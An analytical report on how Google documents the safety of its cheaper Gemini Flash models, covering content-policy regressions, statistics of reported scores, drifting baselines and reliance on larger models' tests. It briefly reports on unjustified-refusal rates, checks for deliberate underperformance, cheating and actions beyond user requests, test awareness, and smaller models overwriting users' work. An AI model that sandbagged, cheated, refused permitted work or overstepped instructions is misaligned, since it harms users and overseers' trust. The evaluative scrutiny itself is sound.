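Of the three companies, Google now documents its cheaper models most regularly, promptly publishing separate cards for Flash and Flash-Lite. But the cards are short, and their scores mostly compare how often a model breaks Google's content rules with how often its predecessor did. For dangerous capabilities, Google has usually referred readers to results for a different model.

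### The cards for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite

Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes the format as part of a plan to publish a card for each model, a technical report for each model family and, "at regular cadences", separate reports on dangerous capabilities.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long. Google updated it on 26 June to reflect the end of the model's preview. The first half covers architecture, training data, hardware and ordinary benchmarks. The safety part lists the kinds of testing Google did and six kinds of forbidden content, including hate speech and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. It then compares the model with Gemini 2.0 Flash on five automated measures. Three count content policy violations in text, in several languages, and in answers about images. The other two measure the tone of refusals and how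 well the model follows instructions while staying safe.

Google gave no scores for its manual testing. Specialist teams attacked the model, and evaluators outside the development team ran "assurance evaluations", but Google reported only that the model performed similarly to 2.0 Flash on content policies. It described the main safety limitations as problems of tone, because the model could sound "preachy". This is a strange choice, since the automated tests in the same card found more violations than for 2.0 Flash.

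The card for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, dated 22 July 2025, repeats much of this text word for word. It is more informative in one way, because Google tested the model with reasoning on and off. Compared with 2.0 Flash-Lite, text violations rose by 1.2 percentage points with reasoning off and by 3.7 with it on. Violations in answers about images fell by 0.4 points with reasoning off and by 5.6 with it on. Customers can also switch reasoning on or off in 2.5 Flash, but its card has only one set of safety results for the finished model and does not state which setting Google used.

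Neither card has dangerous-capability results for its own model. Google wrote that 2.5 Flash "is less capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", which had not reached any Critical Capability Level (CCL), and that Flash was therefore "unlikely to reach critical capability levels". The Flash-Lite card has almost the same wording. Readers who follow the reference find results for Pro, but may have trouble telling which version was tested, because in May 2025 Google renamed the version it had been calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" and gave that name to a newer one.

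In both cards, Google also recommends a technical report by its Gemini Team, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for more detail. The report's abstract introduces 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, along with the older 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. It does not mention 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though Google recommends the report in that model's card.

### Gemini 3 Flash beside Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for Google's next flagship, has more detail on training data, distribution and intended uses than earlier cards. Google hoped this detail would help developers build more responsible products. A month later, Google DeepMind published a five-page card for Gemini 3 Flash that depends heavily on the Pro card.

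| Item | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Own description | See the Pro card |
| Training data and filtering | Own description | See the Pro card |
| Distribution | Own description | "Similar" to Pro; see the Pro card |
| Known limitations and acceptable use | Own description | See the Pro card |
| Testing approach and content policies | Own description | See the Pro card |
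| Risks and mitigations | Own description | See the Pro card |
| Ordinary benchmarks | Own results | Own results |
| Automated content-safety tests | Own results | Own results |
| Human red teaming | Summary | Summary |
| Dangerous capabilities | Own tests, with a separate report | Judged from Pro's results |

Most of these references are harmless. Content policies apply to all Gemini models, and repeating them would only make the card longer. The exception is known limitations, because a smaller model can have weaknesses that a larger one lacks, and a business choosing Flash needs to know about them.

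Gemini 3 Flash's card also adds a measure of unjustified refusals, which replaces the 2.5 Flash card's instruction-following measure, and a statement that the model met Google's launch thresholds for child safety.

### From Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 3.8 Flash

The card dates below come from Google DeepMind's list, which gives the date of the latest update for cards that have been updated. The last column lists the source each card cites for how Google tests its models.

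| Model | Released | Date of card | Testing explained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | 3 March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite card |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash card |
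| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash card |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash card |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* refers directly to the Pro card, but from 3.5 Flash onwards, each card refers to the one before it. Someone who wants to know what content Google forbids 3.8 Flash from producing has to go back through the cards for 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which contains the policies.

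Google has also left old text in the cards when reusing the format. In the 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards, a footnote describes the tone results as a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash, while the column headings name 3.6 and 3.7 Flash. Google also edited the 3.5 Flash-Lite card after publishing it. A later version adds that the company is working on jailbreak resistance, but the list gives only one date for the card, 21 July.

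Each card's main safety evidence is its automated results, which are percentage-point changes from an earlier model's score, not rates. A negative number is an improvement in every column except tone.

| Model | Compared with | Text violations | Other languages | Images | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
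| 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | −8.14 | −0.92 | 0 | +3.04 | +5.32 |

Google does point out some of the bad results. Google DeepMind wrote that 3.8 Flash's safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly". That regression, an increase of 5.4 points, is about as large as the improvement that Google presented as 3.6 Flash outperforming the old model. For 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google acknowledged more unjustified refusals and explained that the model was more cautious on sensitive topics.

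A reader who sees only the latest card can't notice a slow trend. Unjustified refusals have risen with every Flash release since Gemini 3 Flash, by about three points in total, yet Google described them as low each time. The total is only a rough guide because Google keeps changing its tests and warns against comparing results between cards.

The cards for 3.5 to 3.8 Flash give no prompt-injection results, even though Google recommends all four models for work as agents. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* said the model would run Gemini Spark, a personal agent that drafts emails and consolidates files around the clock for subscribers in over 160 countries. OpenAI and Anthropic publish prompt-injection scores for Luna and Haiku, so Google's customers know less about this risk. Google also gives no jailbreak scores, although it mentions jailbreak resistance as a known limitation of 3.6,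 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

### How Google judges dangerous capabilities

For Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind used the same argument as for the 2.5 models. Flash was "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro", and Pro had reached no critical capability level (CCL), so Google considered Flash acceptable to release. Google DeepMind published the Pro results in a separate report, including tests of how far the model could reduce the cost of a major cyberattack.

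The two models were closer in ability than "less capable" suggests. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index, and its page *Gemini 3 Flash* gives Flash a score of 152 and Pro 153. Flash was slightly ahead on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles (34% against 31%). Pro's results were still useful evidence about Flash, but the small gap in ability left little margin of safety.

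By May 2026, Google could no longer argue that Flash was simply weaker than Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows the model ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on several tests of coding and tool use, including a command-line test on which Flash scored 76.2% and Pro 70.3%. Pro remained ahead on abstract puzzles and a broad academic exam.

Google therefore argued instead that 3.5 Flash "does not have meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" compared with 3.1 Pro in the areas its safety framework covers. It also tested Flash directly for hacking, because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold in that area. It reported no score, only that the model "remains below the cyber CCL" (critical capability level).

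In July, Google used the same reasoning for 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. It again ran extra hacking tests on 3.6 Flash but reported none in the Flash-Lite card.

The claim about 3.6 Flash needed more explanation. In Google DeepMind's benchmark table, the model scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. It also scored 49% on a test of long software projects, compared with Pro's 12%. AI research is one of the areas in Google's framework, so these look like material increases. Google may have had good reasons to discount them, since a model can do well at set engineering tasks without being able to run a research project. But the card doesn't include results from the assessment behind its conclusion. The claim is more convincing for 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 39.2% on MLE-Bench, slightly below Pro.

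#### The direct tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash

In August, Google DeepMind tested 3.7 Flash itself in every area of the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The model reached none of the critical capability levels, nor any of the "tracked" capability levels that Google now assesses alongside them. It did reach the alert thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

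In the weapons tests, experts tried to get the model's help with two harmful scenarios and found it modestly more useful than searching the web. Some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google classified the model as below the critical capability level (CCL) because average scores were modest and experts had to push for certain details. People without that expertise would probably get less from the model.

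The other results were more reassuring. In studies with people, 3.7 Flash somewhat influenced their beliefs and behaviour, but not enough to reach the alert threshold for harmful manipulation. It could complete single coding tasks but could not combine them into a whole research project without human help. It was better than 3.1 Pro at working out its situation and could recognise when it was being tested, but it could not get around the test's restrictions.

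This was a large improvement on the earlier Flash cards. If Google had again relied on 3.1 Pro, readers would not have learned that a cheap model had given some experts usable information on weapons. The card still leaves out the average scores, the number of experts and how many succeeded. Google links to a separate framework report on 3.7 Flash for more detail.

Google did not explain in the card why it tested this model directly. The most likely reason is that it no longer had a suitable Pro model to compare it with. Google DeepMind's list has no Pro card after 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and the next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, did not come out until October.

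Three weeks later, Google DeepMind assessed 3.8 Flash using the results for 3.7 Flash, having found no meaningful new capabilities in the areas its framework covers. This comparison is more convincing than the earlier ones because Google had built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash and had tested the older model recently. As before, though, the card gives only the comparison's conclusion.

### Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheaper model of its current generation, on 12 November 2026. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) describes it as the workhorse below Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls it Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows".

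A version of Google DeepMind's model card list whose newest entry is from 5 November has no card for Hydrogen. The launch was a week later, so the missing card isn't evidence that Google was late.

Google has documented its flagship model in far more depth than any Flash model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is over 90 pages long and covers independent external testing, how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks, and whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests. It also includes an alignment assessment that checks for cheating and for actions beyond what a user asked for.

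If Google uses Argon's results to judge Hydrogen, it will have much more evidence about the maximum capabilities of Gemini 4 models than the 2.5 Flash card gave for Gemini 2.5 models. But customers would still need separate results to know how often Hydrogen cheats or exceeds its instructions.

### The argument over short cards

Google DeepMind justifies the short format by saying that the model cards summarise results reported in full in its safety reports. Short cards are also quick to produce, and the recent ones are easy to compare because they use the same five automated measures.

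Leaving the detail to other documents works well for 3.7 Flash, which has its own framework report. It works less well for 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, because the fuller documents behind their conclusions on dangerous capabilities are mainly about Pro models. Fortune reported that critics called Google's first card for 2.5 Pro "meager", and Kevin Bankston worried then that Google might not publish separate results for specialised versions of its models.

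Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, a July 2026 model built to find security flaws in software, supports that concern. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that, with its safety guardrails off, the model did much better than the ordinary 3.5 and 3.6 Flash at finding serious flaws in complex programs such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. Google's list of model cards does not include one for Flash Cyber. The 3.5 Flash card places the ordinary model below the CCL for hacking, but that result may not hold for a version much better at finding flaws.

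## How a safety regression is measured and reported: Gemini 2.5 Flash

In spring 2025, Google reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's content rules more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The increases were 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts containing an image. Google marked regressions in red but gave too little detail about the tests for outsiders to work out how serious the decline was.

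### The preview and the final release

*Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists press articles from 3 May 2025 about the result. Its AI-written summary connects the figures with Google's plan to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls. The entry classifies the case as a hazard because harm was plausible but the articles reported none.

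On 26 June, Google updated the model card for the finished version of 2.5 Flash and kept the preview's results in a second column. Both columns show the change from 2.0 Flash. Increases are bad in the first three rows and good in the last two.

| Automated test | Preview (April) | Final release (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in text | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations in several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
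| Violations in answers about images | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone of refusals | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The preview's figures were the same in June as in May, but the finished model was worse. Its increase in text violations was more than twice the preview's, and it regressed slightly across languages, where the preview had improved slightly. The preview's better-known figures of 4.1 and 9.6 therefore understate the regression in the finished model. Google did not explain in the card what had changed between April and June.

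### What the tests count

Google describes the text test only as "Automated content safety evaluation measuring safety policies". The rest of the card suggests that Google sends a set of prompts to both models, uses an automated grader to decide which answers break the policies, and subtracts the old model's violation rate from the new model's. The image test works the same way, except that the prompt contains a picture and the model answers in text.

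Google did not publish the prompts, the number of prompts, the grader's error rate, or the violation rate of either model. It listed safety filters among the protections in its products but did not state whether they were on during the tests, so readers can't tell how closely the results match what a child would see in the Gemini app.

A model that broke the rules in 9% of ordinary conversations would be unfit for release, but the same rate could be respectable on prompts Google picked because earlier models handled them badly.

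An increase of 8.7 or 12.9 is hard to reconcile with Google's separate assurance evaluations, which found the model similar to 2.0 Flash on content policies. The assurance prompts may have been different, the evaluators may have discarded false alarms, or Google may have used "similar" loosely. Google withheld the assurance prompts from the model's developers to stop them from tuning the model to the test. The assurance results could therefore have been the better evidence if Google had published the numbers.

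### Percentages and percentage points

"An increase of 4.1%" can be absolute or relative. Suppose the old model broke policy on 5.0% of prompts. An absolute increase of 4.1 percentage points would take the rate to 9.1%, while a relative increase of 4.1% would take it only to 5.2%, because 4.1% of 5.0 is about 0.2.

The difference also determines whether the result could be chance. A different sample of prompts would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how large such differences usually are. For two models with violation rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each tested on *n* separate prompts, the standard error of the gap is

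√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

With 1,000 prompts per model, the two readings give very different results:

| Reading of "+4.1%" | Old model | New model | Extra violations per 1,000 prompts | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5.0% | 9.1% | 41 | about 3.6 |
| Relative change | 5.0% | 5.2% | 2 | about 0.2 |

A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be luck. On the first reading, the new model is therefore almost certainly worse on this kind of prompt, while on the second, the test did not detect a difference. With only 200 prompts per model, even the rise from 5.0% to 9.1% would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is not enough to be confident that the new model is worse. Google published no margin of error. If both models answered the same prompts, as they probably did here, it could compare them prompt by prompt, which would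 usually give a smaller margin of error.

Google's description of the scores as "an absolute percentage increase or decrease" supports the first reading, since the phrase most naturally means percentage points. Its later cards are clearer. The July 2026 card for Gemini 3.6 Flash heads the results column "percentage point increase/decrease", and the cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash use "pp". The OECD entry's phrase "4.1% more unsafe text" sounds like a relative change, which would make the regression seem trivial.

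Google did not publish 2.5 Flash's violation rates, but the absolute reading implies a minimum for each. A violation rate can't be below zero, so after rises of 8.7 and 12.9 points, the grader must have flagged the finished 2.5 Flash on at least 8.7% of the text prompts and at least 12.9% of the image prompts. The real rates were higher unless 2.0 Flash's were zero.

These are only minimums. Google's figure also doesn't show the relative increase, which depends on how often 2.0 Flash broke policy. If it did so on 5% of text prompts, the finished 2.5 Flash did so on 13.7%, nearly three times as often. If 2.0 Flash did so on 20%, the new rate was 28.7%, an increase of less than half.

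### Google's explanations

Google attributed part of the result to training the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely, and wrote that new models were "more willing to engage" with prompts that older ones may have wrongly refused. Staff also reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives, meaning acceptable answers that the grader had marked as violations, or "not egregious". The latter mostly involved explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction.

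The training explanation is plausible, since a model that refuses to write a scene for a historical novel produces nothing that could break a rule. The instruction-following score also rose by 33.5 points. But answering a harmless question that the old model refused is not a violation. Greater willingness raises the violation rate only if the model also answers requests it should refuse, or if the grader wrongly marks more of its acceptable answers as violations.

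Other Gemini models show that better instruction-following need not come with more violations. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning on gained 32.0 points on the instruction test over its predecessor, almost as much as 2.5 Flash did. Its violations in answers about images fell, although its text violations rose. Google gave the same explanation for both models, word for word. Gemini 3 Flash later had fewer unjustified refusals and fewer text violations than 2.5 Flash. The models differ in other ways, so these results don't prove that Google was wrong about 2.5 Flash, but they do suggest that it could have avoided some of the regression.

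The explanation about false positives needs more evidence than Google gave. If the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on both models, the mistakes largely cancel out when Google subtracts one score from the other. False positives can explain an increase only if the grader makes more of them on the new model's answers.

Suppose reviewers read all the flagged answers, 50 from the old model and 91 from the new one, in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts.

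| Invented result of the review | Old model: real violations | New model: real violations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader was wrong about 20 old answers and 55 new ones | 30 | 36 | 0.6 points |
| The grader was wrong about 20 old answers and 20 new ones | 30 | 71 | 4.1 points |

In the first case, the regression has almost disappeared, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. In the second, the new model does break the rules more than twice as often. If none of the real violations is severe, Google could truthfully describe either result as overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious, because that description covers both grader errors and real but milder violations. Google did not say how many there were of each.

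Reading only the flagged answers also can't reveal violations the grader missed. Google acknowledged that its automated tests have false negatives and said it was working to reduce them, but did not estimate how common they were.

Google may be right that the regression was mild. Writing a bigoted character's speech for a novelist is much less worrying than giving someone instructions for a weapon. But outsiders can't check this, because the card contains no examples and no breakdown by type of content.

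### What "non-egregious" means

Google labeled the increases in text and image violations for 2.5 Flash "non egregious" but did not define the term in the card. From Google's usage, it seems to mean that reviewers found little or nothing extreme or dangerous among the flagged answers. The label describes how severe the violations were, not how many there were. A business that runs a homework app may care about frequent mild violations as well as rare severe ones.

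Google has since attached the label to changes of very different sizes. It used the label for the 12.9-point rise in 2.5 Flash's image violations, and Google DeepMind used it for a 0.1-point rise across languages in Gemini 3 Flash. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses it for a 0.10-point rise in text violations. In the card for 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind also applied it to a 0.8-point increase in unjustified refusals. A refusal contains no forbidden material, so the label must mean something else there, perhaps that the model refused nothing important.

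The results tables for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash do not use the label, so the 5.4-point rise across languages in 3.8 Flash appears without it. Below that table, Google DeepMind still included the general statement that losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

That statement has become less informative. In the 2.5 Flash card, Google added that the violations involved suggestive or hateful content in creative writing. From Gemini 3 Flash onwards, every Flash card has used the same shorter sentence without this detail. Each release presumably had its own review, and the reviewers must have found somewhat different things in a model that got worse in English and in one that got worse in other languages, but the repeated sentence doesn't describe those differences.

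### The same tests in later Flash models

Adding up the changes in successive Flash cards gives a rough running total since Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percentage points:

| Model | Text | Several languages | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 |
| 3 Flash | +5.6 | +1.65 | +10.6 |
| 3.5 Flash | +1.7 | −0.95 | +10.6 |
| 3.6 Flash | +0.35 | −6.40 | +10.6 |
| 3.7 Flash | +1.52 | −6.88 | +10.6 |
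| 3.8 Flash | +1.12 | −1.48 | +10.6 |

These totals show what a reader who trusted every card would conclude. They are not reliable estimates of how the models compare. Google keeps revising its tests, so a point on the 2025 test may not equal a point on the 2026 test.

Google appears to have reversed nearly all of the 2.5 Flash regression in text safety by July 2026. Safety results across languages improved a good deal in 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, but 3.8 Flash lost nearly two thirds of what its three predecessors had gained.

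The image results are the strangest. Gemini 3 Flash recovered 2.3 of the 12.9 points, and none of the next four cards reports any change. Four new models in a row are unlikely to match their predecessors exactly on a test that they often failed, so the cards are weak evidence that the latest Flash still breaks the rules on images far more often than 2.0 Flash did. If two equally safe models were each tested on a different set of 1,000 prompts and broke policy on about a tenth of them, their counts would match exactly only about 3% of the time. Using the same prompts for both would make a tie more likely, but probably not likely enough to explain four in a row.

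A better explanation is that Google's current image test has become too easy, and every recent model passes nearly all of it. In that case, the models do well on those prompts, but the zeros are little help in judging which model is safer on harder ones. The 2.5 Flash regression on images may have disappeared when Google changed the test or the models, or it may remain. Google could have settled the question by printing the violation rate beside each zero.

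### How a moving baseline hides drift

Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful to a customer who is about to upgrade. It is a poor way to track safety over several generations, because each new model, with any faults it has, becomes the baseline for the next.

A developer could release a model that breaks policy on 5.0% of prompts, followed by five successors, each 1.2 percentage points worse than the last. With 1,000 prompts per model, each increase would be less than 1.2 standard errors, so the developer could honestly report each time that the new model performs much like the previous one. But the fifth successor would break policy on 11.0% of prompts, more than twice the original rate and about five standard errors above it. The developer would have hidden nothing, but no single model card would contain the comparison that shows the problem.

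Google's text results have not drifted like this, because the increases and decreases have mostly cancelled out. But the increase for 3.7 Flash was the same size as each step in the example. Google DeepMind reported 1.17 points more text violations than for 3.6 Flash and described the new model as performing "similarly". That may be fair for one release, but repeating it for several such releases in a row would mislead readers about the total increase, even though each summary would be true.

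Comparing each model only with the previous one can also make a recovery look like progress. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Flash "outperforms" 2.5 Flash on safety, which is correct for text and images. But by the running totals, 3 Flash was still 5.6 points worse than 2.0 Flash on text and 10.6 points worse on images. Someone who read only the December 2025 card would have seen the improvement but not that 2.5 Flash had been unusually weak on safety.

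To detect drift, a developer can keep one old model as a reference and run it on every new version of the test. Google can use 2.0 Flash for this even after it stops selling the model, as long as it keeps the model's files. The developer also needs some prompts that stay the same across versions. But a fixed test stops showing differences between models once they all pass it, and models may learn its prompts in training, so the developer will sometimes have to replace it. The developer can then test the same few models on both the old and new versions and publish both sets of scores, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from the test.

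### What a checkable report would contain

A report of a regression should start with the violation rates of both the new model and the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish both models' scores for many of their tests, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.6 Luna got worse on gore. An entry for the 2.5 Flash preview, with invented numbers, might read "91 violations in 1,000 prompts, compared with 50 for 2.0 Flash, an increase of 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 6.3)." From that one line, readers could see how common violations were and how certain Google was of the change.

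The report should state in the same place whether reasoning was on, whether the outside filters were on, and whether the prompts represent ordinary use or deliberately difficult cases.

If the developer attributes a worse score to false positives, it should publish the results of the human review for both models. The reviewers should not know which model wrote each answer, and they should read a sample of the answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged. The developer can then report the number of real violations by type of content and severity, and define "egregious". A breakdown by content would have been particularly useful in May 2025, when parents had reason to ask whether the extra violations were sexual.

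Google has good reason to keep its assurance prompts secret, even from its own model team. If it published them all, developers could train on them and attackers could learn which requests get through. It could still publish a few examples of each kind, describe how it chose the rest, and let an outside organisation rerun the full test under a confidentiality agreement.

The last item is the reason for releasing the model despite the regression. According to Google's card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance results and made the decision. Google has not published the child-safety thresholds it applied to later Flash models, or said how large an increase in violations would have stopped the release of 2.5 Flash.

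## Whether tests on a larger model can stand in for the smaller ones

Developers that test a cheaper model lightly usually argue that it is less capable than a model they have already judged safe to release. Anthropic used this argument in June 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5, which is priced between its Haiku and Opus models. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with its Opus and Mythos models. It therefore ran only automated tests for biological risk. It did not run trials to measure how much the model helps people or ask weapons experts to try to get dangerous help from it.

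A developer can argue that tests on a larger model cover a smaller one and still report on the smaller one at length. The Sonnet 5 card has more than 140 pages, most of them about tests of Sonnet 5 itself. But Google used much the same argument to leave all dangerous-capability results out of its Gemini 2.5 Flash card.

The argument also treats three claims as one: that the cheaper model can do no more harm than the larger one, that it behaves at least as well, and that the same safeguards protect it. The Sonnet 5 card shows why each claim needs separate evidence. Sonnet 5 scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, which is consistent with the first claim. But Anthropic also found it less well aligned than its recent Opus and Mythos models, which counts against the second.

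### What a less capable model can do

The case for relying on a larger model's test results is strongest for dangerous capabilities. If the larger model falls below a risk threshold and the smaller one is no better at the relevant skill, the smaller one falls below it too.

Tests on a larger model can stand in for tests on a smaller one only if the larger model is below the threshold. If it is above, the smaller model could be on either side. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so it had to test GPT-6 Sol and Luna before it could give them the lower rating of High. Eight weeks later, Sol's successor reached Critical too. A smaller model can also match the larger one in one area of risk and rank below it in another. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity,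 but only Astra High in AI self-improvement.

Whether the larger model's results apply to a smaller one also depends on why the developer judged the larger model safe. If it could not do the dangerous task, a weaker model in the same family probably can't either. But if it could, and the developer relied on filters to block attempts, the weaker model may need filters too.

Within one generation, the larger model is usually more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's hacking challenges, followed by Terra and then Luna. In the next generation, GPT-6 Sol wrote working exploits for 22.1% of the flaws in another test, and GPT-6 Luna did so for 11.6%.

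The largest model does not always score highest, though. Terra did best of the three GPT-5.6 models on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, with 84.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. That was above the 80% threshold for the High level, although OpenAI thinks the test may now be too easy for models. On two of the four biology tests that OpenAI uses for the Critical level, GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than the flagship, Astra (0.534 against 0.528, and 0.463 against 0.45). Both models were below the thresholds, which were 0.60 and 0.75, so the differences did not affect the result. They would have mattered if the flagship had scored just under a threshold, because the smaller model could then have been over it. OpenAI also warns that test scores are a lower bound on what a model can do.

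#### Older flagships and specialised models

The comparison is less reliable when the larger model comes from an earlier generation. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Terra as having "competitive performance to GPT‑5.5", the previous flagship, at half the price. Terra beat GPT-5.5 on the hacking challenges, at finding bugs in real research experiments, and at speeding up the training of a small language model. Using GPT-5.5's results as an upper limit would have understated Terra's abilities in all three areas. Google took this risk when it judged Gemini 3.6 Flash by the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Flash beat by a wide margin on some engineering tests.

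Results from an older flagship can still be useful if the developer runs the same tests on the smaller model, as OpenAI did before it skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna. On three of the four tests for High, Luna scored between 6 and 10 percentage points below the older flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are much better evidence than a general statement that Luna is the weaker model.

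A model that ranks higher overall can still do worse at a narrow skill. One of OpenAI's tests asks a model to pick out the one protein in five that binds to its target. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 3.5% of the problems, the newer GPT-5.5 solved 0.4%, and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro solved none. All three scored far below the 30% threshold.

Specialised training is the clearest reason to think a larger model's test results might not apply to a smaller one. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for the life sciences and has sections on eight biology tests, including the four that OpenAI used for the Critical level in the GPT-6 card. Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, a similar case, was much better than the ordinary Flash models at finding serious software flaws. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that it had not optimised the model for hacking and that any hacking skill probably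 came from the model's general ability. Every developer that relies on a larger model's results could include a similar statement.

#### Many cheap attempts

Comparing the models' scores on a single attempt also leaves out price. Suppose a flagship completes a hacking task half the time, and a small model completes it one time in ten. If the attempts are independent, the small model has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Those ten attempts can still cost less than one with the flagship.

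Getting more attempts for the same money matters more in hacking than in biology, because an attacker can see immediately whether an exploit works, while a novice can't easily tell which of ten laboratory protocols is correct. The advantage is smaller than it would be if attempts were independent, which they rarely are. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, as GPT-6 Luna did on recently disclosed flaws. Still, OpenAI's definition of High includes a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and cost is one of those bottlenecks. A developer that wants to rely on the larger model's result should therefore compare what the two models can do for the same money, as well as what each can do in one attempt.

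### How a smaller model behaves

In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI used different reasoning settings for capability and behaviour tests because capability tests measure the most a model can do, while behaviour tests measure what it tends to do.

The larger model's results don't set an upper limit on how badly a smaller one may behave. A weaker model may break a rule because it misunderstands the request, loses track of its instructions or never learned exactly where the rule applies, while a stronger one may do so because it is more persistent or better at getting round obstacles. Which of these matters more depends on the test, as the GPT-5.6 card shows. In this selection, 1 is a perfect score.

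| Test | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding overwriting a user's work | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Doing so and completing the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Gore | 0.800 | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sexual content | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.944 |
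| Simulated conversations about self-harm | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| Prompt injection through search and other tools | – | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |

The smaller models were worse at protecting a user's work. Luna overwrote something in 27% of tasks and Sol in 17%, so a business that judged Luna by Sol's score would greatly underestimate the damage. OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, but if each model attempted at least 135, the gap would be at least about two standard errors and so unlikely to be luck. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain, because OpenAI used to test and release its models with extra instructions to be careful and dropped these for GPT-5.6.

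On difficult requests for forbidden content, by contrast, Terra scored higher than Sol in seven of the eight categories, and Luna scored higher than Sol in six. Sol had the worst score of the three on self-harm. Using Sol's results for the cheaper models would have understated their performance on most kinds of content and overstated it on gore.

#### How much the gore scores can show

OpenAI did not publish the number of gore prompts either, but it can be estimated from the scores. The card gives gore scores for seven models, and 65 is the smallest number of prompts that could produce all seven scores. With 65 prompts, GPT-5.5 would have passed 52, Sol 46, Terra 39 and Luna 38. A set of 130 would also fit, but only if all seven models happened to pass an even number. So 65 is a reasonable inference, though it could be wrong if OpenAI averaged several runs.

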